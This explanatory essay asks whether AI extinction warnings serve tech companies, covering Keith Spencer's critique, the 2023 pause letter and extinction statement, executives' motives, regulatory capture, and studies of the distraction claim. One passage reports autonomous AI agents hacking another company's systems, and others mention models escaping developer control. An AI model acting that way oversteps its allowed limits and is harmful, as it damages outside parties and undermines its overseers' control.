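# Keith A. Spencer and the argument that AI doom narratives serve tech capital

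## What has Keith A. Spencer written about Silicon Valley and AI?

Keith A. Spencer is a writer and social critic from California and a former senior editor at Salon, a left-leaning American online magazine. He wrote the book *A People's History of Silicon Valley*. He writes about what technology companies do to the people who work for them, live near them and use their products.

Since 2023, some critics have made an argument about artificial intelligence (AI) that is similar in spirit to Spencer's work. They object to the doom narrative, the public claim that advanced AI may wipe out humanity or take control from it. They say this narrative serves tech capital, meaning the owners, investors and executives who profit from technology companies. They argue that the warnings help sell AI products, concentrate power in a few firms, and draw attention away from workers and from harm that AI already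 does.

It is unclear whether Spencer himself makes this argument, as no essay by him on the risk of extinction from AI has been found. One may well exist, since he also writes on Substack and the lists of his work are incomplete. Salon's *Keith A. Spencer (page 12)* is blank, and Salon's *Keith A. Spencer (page 16)* has mostly picture captions instead of titles. He seems to have still been writing for the magazine when the AI debate took off, since his main author page, Salon's *Keith A. Spencer*, includes an April 2023 picture of Jack Teixeira, the national guardsman suspected of leaking secret documents on Discord.

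Other people wrote Salon's criticism of the AI industry and the philosophy around it. Torres (2022), in *Selling "longtermism"*, criticized the public relations of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important things anyone can do now. *Here's what it will take to pop the bubble* (2026) is about the writer Cory Doctorow, who argues that AI's dominance is not inevitable. Spencer's own views on the industry appear in his writing on older technologies, most of it published around 2019.

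### The valley before the chips

Before the Santa Clara Valley made semiconductors, it grew fruit and nuts, and Spencer's family owned some of the apricot, plum and walnut orchards. His great-great-grandmother came west by covered wagon in roughly the 1870s, from Iowa to Oregon and then down to California. His grandfather was born in Mountain View and lived in the Bay Area all his life, apart from the Second World War, until he was evicted from his home in Menlo Park at the age of 90. Venture capitalists moved into the house. His grandfather and his partner moved to Chico, in the Central Valley, because they could afford it, and his dementia got worse.

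Spencer told this story to Andrew O'Hehir, Salon's executive editor, in *From apricots to Apple* (2019), a long Salon interview about the book. The story explains why he dislikes the phrase "tech community", since nobody from that community had spoken up for his grandfather. But it describes one family's misfortune, and Spencer offers no figures to support it. O'Hehir, who told readers at the start that he was Spencer's boss, did not press him for any.

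The book takes its title and method from the historian Howard Zinn, whose *A People's History of the United States* set the pattern for histories of ordinary people rather than leaders. Spencer wanted to do the same for the workers who built Silicon Valley and the residents who had to leave, whom the publisher describes as "exploited, displaced, and made obsolete by the tech industry". The book runs from the colonization of the Bay Area through the first Macintosh to social media. Spencer's charges are in the subtitle, *How the Tech Industry Exploits Workers, Erodes Privacy and Undermines Democracy*, as given in UnHerd's *Keith A. Spencer*.

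Spencer's history begins with the defense industry, an eager customer of the valley's early semiconductor makers because it wanted integrated circuits for intercontinental missiles. It then moves to IBM, Microsoft and Apple, and after them the internet. At that point Spencer found that he could no longer write only about a place and had to write what he calls a dual history. Half is about Northern California, and half is about an industry whose supply chain includes the Foxconn factories in China, where workers assemble Apple's products, and the mines of the Democratic Republic of Congo, which supply metals for microchips.

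Spencer has since returned to writing about Silicon Valley as a place. His Guardian essay *Long before tech bros, Silicon Valley had a highly developed society* is about the people who lived there before the tech industry. His work has also appeared in the Washington Post, Jacobin and Dissent, according to his Al Jazeera author page, *Keith A Spencer*.

### An industry like any other

Spencer's main claim in the Salon interview is that Silicon Valley has always sold itself as the place that creates the future. He argues that people in the West tend to equate technology with progress, so companies labeled "tech" get credit for progress even when they are, for instance, weakening democratic institutions. Apart from the rhetoric, he sees the industry as an ordinary business. The car and snack-food industries "are not really fundamentally different", he says, because they want to make money and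 "they'll do whatever they can in the process".

Spencer traces belief in the rhetoric to the end of the Cold War, when many people concluded that liberal capitalist democracy was the best arrangement available and that politics had nothing further to offer. Young people who wanted to change the world turned instead to the technology industry. He has met many who studied business or computing for that reason, which puzzles him, because he would have picked politics or art. O'Hehir suggested that nobody had capitalized on this more effectively than Steve Jobs. Spencer agreed that Jobs was a brilliant marketer, who turned himself into a brand with the turtlenecks and the way he moved on stage, but added that he "ran over so many people to get to where he got".

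He also thinks that companies create the wants they serve. Ten years earlier, he says, he would have found it strange for someone to share a picture of their breakfast. But social media companies made more money when people spent more time at the screen, so they needed people to share such things constantly and worked to make it normal. O'Hehir remarked that publishers had never built such a myth around themselves, though the printing press also remade economic life. Spencer replied that printing "didn't have the PR apparatus".

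In the interview, Spencer also discusses who gets to speak with authority. He studied physics as an undergraduate and later taught science and mathematics in San Francisco and Menlo Park. He came away with a low opinion of "STEM supremacy", the belief that science, technology, engineering and mathematics are better forms of knowledge than the rest. He recalls that his fellow physics students thought understanding physics meant understanding the world. He says scientists feel free to comment on all of world affairs, but he doesn't find historians commenting on particle physics. He explains this with an idea from the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard, that where religion no longer gives people a common point of reference, many people have only science and mathematics left to fill that role.

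Few would dispute that technology companies want to make money, and Spencer is careful about some of his other claims. Asked whether the industry had caused the fragmentation of society or only profited from it, he said that a far more unequal world was probably coming anyway, and that technology companies had made it worse. The argument is weak because a company's motive for making a claim is little evidence of whether the claim is true, just as a car advertisement can be both self-serving and accurate.

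### Climate change as a source of income

Spencer's writing on climate change gives a more exact version of the argument. Spencer (2019), in an August essay for Salon, considers companies that would remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere at public expense. If they removed all of the excess, nobody would need their services any longer, and their shareholders would be unhappy. They would make more money by prolonging the problem for as long as possible and continuing to bill the public sector. He calls this "the perfect grift", with the added irony that the industry would be collecting money for problems that technology had largely created. A headline in Salon's *Keith A. Spencer (page 3)* expresses the same idea: "Why solve climate change when you can monetize it?"

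Spencer also argues that capitalism treats the environment as an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction and so doesn't appear in the company's accounts. He says this leads to waste and pollution, and that such a system cannot be compatible with the survival of life on Earth. He calls faith in a technological fix "magical thinking" that people have picked up from Silicon Valley.

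The reasoning about shareholders has a gap. If a carbon-removal company with competitors worked slowly to keep the problem going, a rival would take the contract. The grift Spencer describes needs a monopoly, an agreement among the companies, or a government that pays without checking the results. All of these happen, but someone would have to show that one of them was happening here. The same reasoning would also apply to dentists, who would lose their living if teeth stopped decaying.

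### Can the reasoning be carried over to AI?

In both the interview and the climate essay, Spencer takes something that a company claims to be doing for humanity, asks how the company earns its money and who is worse off as a result, and concludes that the claim is a sales pitch. Someone could easily apply this method to AI. A company that describes its own product as powerful enough to end the human race is making about the largest claim a company could make, and Spencer would ask who profits from it.

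That step is an inference, though, and nobody should attribute it to him. It is also less straightforward than it looks, for a few reasons.

One difficulty in extending Spencer's comparison to the doom narrative is that the claims he takes apart in the interview are promises of a better future and a changed world, not warnings. Makers of cars and snack food generally play down the damage their goods can do, so if AI companies were just like them, one would expect them to keep quiet about extinction. Anyone who extends the comparison has to explain why AI companies would gain from talking about it.

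The climate essay offers a partial explanation, since the threat it describes brings in money. But that threat is real, and Spencer is angry because he thinks so. The same argument applied to AI would accuse companies of building something dangerous and then charging for protection from it. That is a serious accusation, but it would mean the danger is worse than the companies admit, which doesn't support the idea that the danger is made up.

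Spencer does take some warnings about technology seriously. He told Salon about a speaker at a Stanford conference in 2005 who predicted a "participatory panopticon", a society in which people would willingly hand over their private lives to watchers they could not see. This was before most people had heard of Facebook. Spencer thinks the prediction came true, and he quotes the speaker in his book. When asked whether he had foreseen the trouble with social media, he said he had listened to the people who did.

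Many of those who warn about AI are scientists with opinions on the fate of civilization, so Spencer's complaint about STEM supremacy could be used against them. It works well enough against a physicist, but less well against computer scientists who helped invent the methods they warn about. Even they, however, aren't trained to predict what societies and governments will do with those methods.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

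The dispute over doom narratives centers on two short documents from the spring of 2023, both of which draw on the older idea of "existential risk." The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in 2002, as Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (2021) recounts. It means a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Under the second part of the definition, a future in which people survive but have permanently lost control of their affairs to machines could count as an existential catastrophe.

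Three years later Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which received large sums from Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Wealthy technologists were funding research on existential risk well before ChatGPT existed. This gives critics of the industry a reason for suspicion, but it also makes it unlikely that anyone invented the worry to sell chatbots.

The pause letter came first. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published it on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. The signatories included Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and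 Stuart Russell, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" covers more than extinction. The first questions in the passage reprinted by the magazine Skeptic are whether people should let machines flood their information channels with propaganda, and whether to automate away all the jobs, "including the fulfilling ones". These are followed by questions about nonhuman minds that might replace humanity and the loss of control over civilization. The letter's statement that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders" would fit in Spencer's book.

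The extinction statement followed on 30 May 2023, from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. Its single sentence says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...", such as pandemics and nuclear war. The lead signatories were Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the neural networks behind current AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and the heads of other leading laboratories came next, as Lovely (2024) reported in *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, published in the socialist magazine Jacobin. Those heads included Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. In October of that year, Hinton and Bengio were also listed first on a position paper about "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems", which Harari and the Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman joined.

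Altman signed the extinction statement, which required nothing of anyone, but not the pause letter, which would have required OpenAI to stop training its next model. A skeptic can read this as a sign that he is willing to talk about extinction as long as doing so doesn't restrict his company. But someone who believed in the danger and thought a six-month halt was a poor remedy would also have signed only the statement.

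## Do warnings of extinction help the companies that build AI?

Critics who think extinction warnings help AI companies usually point to one of two benefits. A company may advertise the power of its product by calling it dangerous, or it may ask for regulation, hoping for rules that its rivals can't afford to follow. Critics made both charges in the spring of 2023 and again in the autumn of 2026, when the heads of the leading laboratories began asking governments to slow them down.

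### Danger as advertising

The journalist Brian Merchant set out the marketing claim in March 2023, soon after the pause letter, in a column for the Los Angeles Times, *Afraid of AI?* Altman had just said he was "a little bit scared" of the technology, and Merchant wondered why an executive would keep saying such things about his own product. His answer runs roughly like this:

1. Buyers of automation want power, so a frightening product doesn't put them off.
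2. Talk of catastrophe makes a chatbot look powerful, and curious people try it.
3. Those people bring in little money, since the premium version of ChatGPT cost $20 a month. OpenAI was probably counting on large companies, such as its partner Microsoft.
4. Large companies buy automation partly because they are afraid that competitors will get it first. Merchant took this from the historian David Noble, who studied the factory automation of the 1970s and 1980s.

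Merchant also thought OpenAI's conduct showed its fears were insincere. He wrote that people who were truly worried about a product would not put it in a search engine open to billions. Altman argued that an early release let OpenAI make its mistakes "while the stakes are fairly low".

Most of the money comes in at the fourth step, where customers fear losing business. A manager who buys ChatGPT because a competitor has it won't learn from a warning about extinction whether the program can write advertising copy. Merchant treats OpenAI's research on jobs as part of the same frenzy, including its estimate that about 19% of jobs could have at least half their tasks exposed to language models. That estimate is much closer to a sales pitch than the extinction statement is.

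Investors are a more plausible audience, since they might pay a lot for a small chance of owning the most powerful technology ever made. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, credits the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine with the point that Altman's talk of ending the world is "a very good sales pitch". Governments could also be customers. Rae Hodge raised this possibility in Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023), the day after the extinction statement, though she thought it too early to say whether OpenAI wanted government contracts.

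The linguist Emily Bender makes a harsher version of this argument, in which AI doesn't have the power that companies advertise. She told the BBC in 2026 that the warnings belong to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

None of these critics offers sales figures. Some of the better evidence of a benefit comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits chose Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, and that customers and the media sometimes respond in a similar way. But they are responding to a reputation for care, which a company can have without predicting extinction. Newcomer and Dotan (2026) make the same point in their headline, *Anthropic's Pro-Regulation Message Is Good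 Marketing Because It's Sincere*.

The warnings may also hurt the companies, because warnings that frighten investors also frighten voters. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) reported that voters in the midterm elections had shown they were "unhappy about AI", and that Democratic leaders, who take control of Congress in January, want a bill. It is hard to say whether the companies have benefited overall.

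### Rules that shut out rivals

Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, two weeks before he signed the extinction statement. He proposed a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licenses. To many critics this looked like regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage.

The argument starts with the cost of following rules, much of which is the same for large and small companies. If audits and paperwork cost $20 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on compliance, while a startup with $40 million would spend half of its revenue. Some startups would give up and others would never begin, leaving the large companies with fewer competitors. The doom narrative provides an excuse for such rules, because people who think AI could kill everyone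 may be content to leave it to a few licensed firms.

How much of this would happen depends on how powerful a model must be to require a license. If only the most powerful models required one, a startup building an app on somebody else's model wouldn't need a license, but the rule would hinder a company trying to catch up with OpenAI or researchers who want to give a powerful model away.

In the same month, Altman talked about leaving the European Union over its proposed AI rules, though he took this back within days. Salon quoted the technology writer Robert Bateman, who saw Altman's remark as a reason not to take the extinction statement seriously. The remark counts against the simplest form of the capture claim, because a company that wanted costly rules to hurt its rivals should have welcomed the European rules. It fits better with the idea that Altman wanted to choose the rules himself.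 But by Bateman's account, the rules Altman objected to were about disclosing training data, and someone could sincerely fear extinction and see no use in such rules.

### Benefit, motive and truth

People arguing about the doom narrative often conflate whether the companies gain from it, whether they spread it for that reason, and whether it is false. A roofer who goes door to door after a hailstorm, telling people their roofs are damaged, will make money if they believe him. His motive may be the money, or he may have seen holes. Either way, someone has to inspect the roofs to find out whether he is right.

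Evidence about sales and legislation can help show whether AI companies gain from warnings of extinction. Evidence of their motives would include what their leaders said before they had anything to sell and what they have given up since. Neither kind of evidence would show whether people can keep control of very capable machines, which depends on how the machines behave and how well anyone can check them.

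Unlike most of the critics, Karpf separates whether the warnings are sincere from whether they are true and what effect they have. He thinks the insiders who warn of extinction are sincere but probably wrong, and that their warnings set off another round of hype anyway. He attributes their error to their membership in the Rationalist community, an online movement devoted to thinking more clearly, which he regards as something like a cult. That would explain how many clever people could share a mistake, but he doesn't show that they are mistaken. Big Technology's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* describes another possibility, that some people come to believe in the danger in good faith and others with different aims exploit that belief.

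Motive still matters to anyone who has to rely on what others say. If the warnings of AI executives were the only reason to worry about AI, their interest in its success would be a good reason to stop worrying.

### Which executives warned, and when

The people with the most AI to sell were generally not the keenest to talk about extinction, though they should have been if such talk sold AI. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, told Wired in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that train large models, compared the technology to a microwave oven.

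Mark Zuckerberg seems to have thought that warnings of extinction were bad for business. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he invited Elon Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm.

This is strong evidence against a conspiracy of the whole technology industry, but weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon had many other products to sell, while a young laboratory with one product and an enormous need for capital might gain much more from its technology seeming dangerous.

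Altman has been less consistent. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In June he said that AI would most likely end the world, but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". By November 2023, a few months after signing the extinction statement, he was saying he didn't think everyone would go extinct. In a September 2024 essay, *The Intelligence Age*, the only drawback he named was change in the labor market.

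His emphasis shifted as OpenAI grew into a large business with investors to reassure, so it is reasonable to suspect that he says what suits him. But if the warnings were a sales technique, it is odd that he dropped them while he still had so much to sell. He has since returned to them. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that on 30 November 2026 he and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Self-interest can explain each of these changes after the fact, but a theory that fits both the warnings and the silence doesn't predict much.

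The critics' argument is harder to apply to Amodei. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, found a 62-page record of an October 2013 debate in which Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence. At the time, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, and he had no job in technology. In a 2017 podcast, when he was an ordinary employee of OpenAI, Amodei worried about an arms race and hoped that companies could cooperate. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories that would work with an international body. Hedley recalls that Brockman kept asking how this would help OpenAI raise money and win.

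Alexander goes too far in calling the stories of a corporate plot "clearly false". He has good evidence that Amodei did not invent the worry to sell Claude, Anthropic's AI model. But an executive can come to find a long-held belief useful, and can choose when to publicize it. In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). The suggestion depended on other developers agreeing and on some means of enforcement, so the company gave up little by making it.

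Actions that cost a company money are better evidence of its motives than statements are. Amodei disclosed in November that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, VandeHei and Allen reported. Six weeks is a short delay, and the account is Amodei's own, but delaying a model would be an expensive way to advertise while racing OpenAI and Google.

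The pause letter is also hard to read as advertising, since its signatories wanted the laboratories to stop the work that brought in their customers. Musk is the obvious exception, because he announced his own AI company, xAI, a few months after signing, and a halt at the level of GPT-4 would have given him time to catch up.

### Warnings from people outside the companies

The claim that extinction warnings are marketing does little to explain warnings from people who have nothing to sell. Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company ties. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". That wording includes futures in which people survive but are not in charge, so the figure is not an estimate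 of extinction alone. Many of these researchers depend on public interest in AI for grants and students, though they have far less at stake than a company founder.

Alexander also cites the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He says neither was affiliated with a major AI company, which is true of Hinton only after he left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and isn't worried about extinction, so if money explained people's opinions on the subject, it would have to explain his as well.

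Some employees risked or gave up a lot of money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, though this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and probably gave up millions. Karpf replies that Coxon would most likely have another well-paid job in AI safety within a week. That may be true, but Coxon already had a well-paid job, so the prospect of another would have been a weak reason to resign.

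Independent people disagree about the risk. In 2023, Salon quoted Cheryl Rofer, a retired nuclear scientist who also had nothing to sell, calling the claim of an extinction risk "BS" and saying that global warming and nuclear weapons were the real dangers. Settling this disagreement requires arguments about the technology.

### Overstated ability and useful publicity

"Hype" can mean that a company exaggerates what its product does, or just that it gets publicity that raises the product's value. In 2023 the critics mostly meant both. Merchant made fun of a senator who believed that ChatGPT had taught itself advanced chemistry, and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru said that the claim of "human-competitive intelligence" was one of the biggest harms of language models.

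Two events in 2026 have weakened the charge of exaggeration, and Bender's phrase "unsubstantiated claims of power" describes them poorly. Barrett (2026), a critic who calls the chief executives' warnings misdirection, describes in *Making Sense of AI Dread?* how swarms of autonomous agents made by OpenAI hacked into another company's systems in July. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but VandeHei and Allen reported that it alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group.

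These systems could still fall far short of threatening humanity, and a sound warning can also be good publicity. Anthropic disclosed the encryption attack on the day Amodei published his essay on regulation, and a reader could conclude from the two that AI needs rules and that Claude must be very capable.

### The 2026 dispute over pacing AI

Matt Stoller, a writer on monopoly, revived the argument about power in September 2026 in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, an essay that The Lever republished after Coxon's resignation. Stoller (2026) accuses AI executives of having "engineered a slow-motion panic". He notes that Anthropic was about to sell shares at a valuation of trillions of dollars, while the leading companies were probably unprofitable and faced competition from cheap Chinese models. Companies in that position would have strong reason to want fewer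 competitors.

Stoller admits that AI is improving and that some dangerous things have happened. His claim that the panic was "engineered" is weaker. He says it had been building for a month, and the warnings he describes include Coxon's. It is hard to see why executives preparing a share sale would arrange for a researcher to say publicly that they were acting irresponsibly.

On 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Altman agreed within hours. In his November essay, Amodei proposed legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced models. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or a release. He still opposes a pause, which he calls "both infeasible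 and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called this "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that large laboratories can absorb fixed costs, "especially when their product is a single model family", but the many businesses that make small custom models can't. Sacks had already accused Amodei in August of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licenses. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

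Sacks is right about fixed costs, but Amodei is proposing rules for frontier AI, the most capable models. Whether they would burden a small firm depends on how Congress defines the frontier. A high threshold would address much of Sacks's objection. It would also exempt smaller downloadable models, which worry safety advocates because users can remove their safeguards.

A draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers, and that Politico published in October, is better evidence of self-interest. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model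 escaping its developer's control.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticizes several of the bill's provisions. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would have to weigh the harm to the developer. Outside evaluators could certify themselves. The bill would override state laws on frontier AI, and the department could never set standards for what counts as a safe model. Hashim credits Anthropic with good provisions on security and automated AI research, but thinks the company put its business interests first.

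This is a company trying to shape the law to suit itself, as the critics said it would, but not in the way Sacks described. Evaluators who certify themselves will be cheap, so a small company could afford them as easily as Anthropic could. The draft would protect Anthropic from the government more than from its competitors. After the leak, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change.

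An earlier article in Transformer, *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, had already argued that Amodei's plan at the time, to require transparency first and binding rules later, was far too slow for the dangers he described. The mismatch could mean that he doesn't believe his own warnings, or that he proposed what he thought Congress would pass.

Other companies have resisted regulation. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, an early attempt at binding safety requirements, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. A later Wall Street Journal story had the headline *Tech Titans Amass Multimillion-Dollar War Chests to Fight AI Regulation*. If regulation reliably crushed small rivals, the largest firms would presumably fight it less.

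In late September 2026 the laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. VandeHei and Allen wrote that by early December there were still no new laws and no real enforcement. People who distrust the companies disagree about what to do next. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation that isn't left to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf also wants regulation, but not from the Trump administration, and would rather slow the industry by fighting its data centers.

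## Do warnings of extinction draw attention away from workers and present harms?

Many critics of the doom narrative argue that talk of extinction takes some of the limited supply of attention, money and lawmakers' time away from people whom AI is already hurting. They care more about this than about whether AI executives mean what they say. Even a sincere and correct warning can do harm if it keeps people from dealing with something more urgent.

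Lennard (2026) made this argument in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept two days after Amodei called for a slowdown. Whatever the executives believe, she writes, such warnings are "highly convenient" for anyone who would rather not deal with the damage AI is already doing. Her examples include data centers and AI "war machines". She also finds the timing suspicious, since the executives spoke up just as schools were starting to ban AI from classrooms and people of all political views were turning against data centers.

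Coxon had resigned shortly before, which is a simpler explanation for the timing. Lennard's examples also fit her argument poorly, because opposition to data centers grew even though prominent people had by then been warning of extinction for more than three years. It might have grown faster without the warnings, but she doesn't show this.

Hanna and Bender made this claim in Scientific American in 2023, in *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*, at about the time of the extinction statement. Other critics have since named more neglected harms. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) adds strained power grids, depleted water, exploited labor and invasive surveillance. In an interview for Democracy Now!'s *Hyperscale* (2026), the technology journalist Paris Marx called the idea that AI might decide to wipe out humanity "a mix of science fiction and delusion".

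Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. Attention, money and lawmaking time are limited.
2. Talk of extinction uses some of them up.
3. Without that talk, they would have gone to people AI is harming now.
4. Those people need them more.

Few people would dispute the first two steps. In Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, Blake Richards and three other researchers defended the idea that attention is limited and added that people take cues from each other about what to attend to. But it doesn't follow that present harms get less attention. Someone who reads an article about AI and extinction might otherwise have read about football, and a person who starts to worry about one danger from AI may become more alert to the rest. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues that worrying about one danger usually does make people more alert to others.

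The claim that these warnings are a distraction depends on how likely extinction is. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance at more than 10% within a decade. If he is anywhere near right, extinction is not a distraction from the problem of AI. Marx can call it a distraction because he thinks the danger is imaginary, so the claim can't replace an argument about whether the danger is real.

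Some dangers are also hard to assign to either side. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that the technology world is too busy with imaginary doomsdays to notice a real danger that arose between nuclear powers. That is a present harm from military AI, but the extinction statement also names nuclear war as a danger.

Evidence on the third step has to come from several places, because the public might stop worrying about present harms, lawmakers might neglect them, or foundations might stop funding research on them. Any one of these could happen without the others.

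### Testing the public

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on 10,800 members of the public in three online survey experiments in 2024. The first two experiments had 3,000 participants each, and the third had 4,800. Everyone in the first and third was in the United States, while half of those in the second were in Britain.

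Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, that presented AI as a catastrophic danger. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various problems, how likely those problems were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened. Not every study used all three ratings.

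On a five-point scale, people who read the extinction headlines rated AI about a quarter of a point more capable of causing a catastrophe. If the headlines had also distracted them from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
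| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, so they corrected for the likelihood of a few chance findings. After the correction, only the rise of 0.18 is clearly more than chance. The fall of 0.42, the only result that looks like distraction, just misses the usual threshold, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051, and it didn't reappear in the larger third study. Participants consistently thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophes.

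Hoes announced the result on social media with the phrase "sci-fi doom", so she doesn't seem to have been hoping to defend the doom narrative. The result is good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make people dismiss bias or job losses.

The study is weaker evidence about the effects of years of coverage, because participants read five headlines and answered straight away. Their ratings also don't show how they would divide limited time. A person can rate extinction and job loss nine out of ten each, but an evening spent campaigning against one can't be spent on the other. Hoes described the finding modestly, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

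The experiments provide even less evidence about people in power. A senator could remain just as worried about layoffs while her committee spends the spring on biological weapons instead.

### What lawmakers have done

Critics can point to Britain, where Prime Minister Rishi Sunak convened an international summit on existential risk from AI in 2023. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reply that international meetings naturally focus on global dangers, just as climate summits deal more with warming than with local air pollution. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords called the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

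Swoboda and colleagues find little sign that extinction warnings distracted American policymakers up to 2024. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job displacement. In California, Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed the one major bill aimed at preventing catastrophe. Risto Uuk, a co-author, has a stake in the answer because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter. The examples are easy to check, but they can't show what lawmakers would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

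Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. A regulator focused mostly on today's harms might require companies to remove biased and toxic material from their training data, which might do nothing to prevent extinction.

*Regulating AI* (2026) provides more systematic evidence by comparing reports by AI committees in American states with research on how people use computers. Misinformation came up in 44% of the committee reports. None of them discussed AI pursuing its own goals or coming into conflict with human values, though 48% of the research papers did. Warnings of extinction don't seem to have distracted state committees, at least, from present harms. But committee reports are not laws, and the comparison doesn't cover Congress.

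The critics' fear looks most plausible in Congress in late 2026, where much of the argument is about pacing the most powerful models. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model over biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and none of those grounds covers constant surveillance of a warehouse worker. Congress hasn't passed anything like it yet, but if it did and then considered AI dealt with, Lennard would have a very good example of extinction warnings drawing attention away from workers.

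### Where the money goes

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that the Future of Life Institute received more than $600 million for work on existential risk. That is a very large sum for a nonprofit, but it is unclear whether the donor, Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, would otherwise have given the money to people who study biased software.

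*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) describes the spending as "resource misallocation" and gives rising research costs as an example. But rising costs don't show that anyone took the money from work on present harms.

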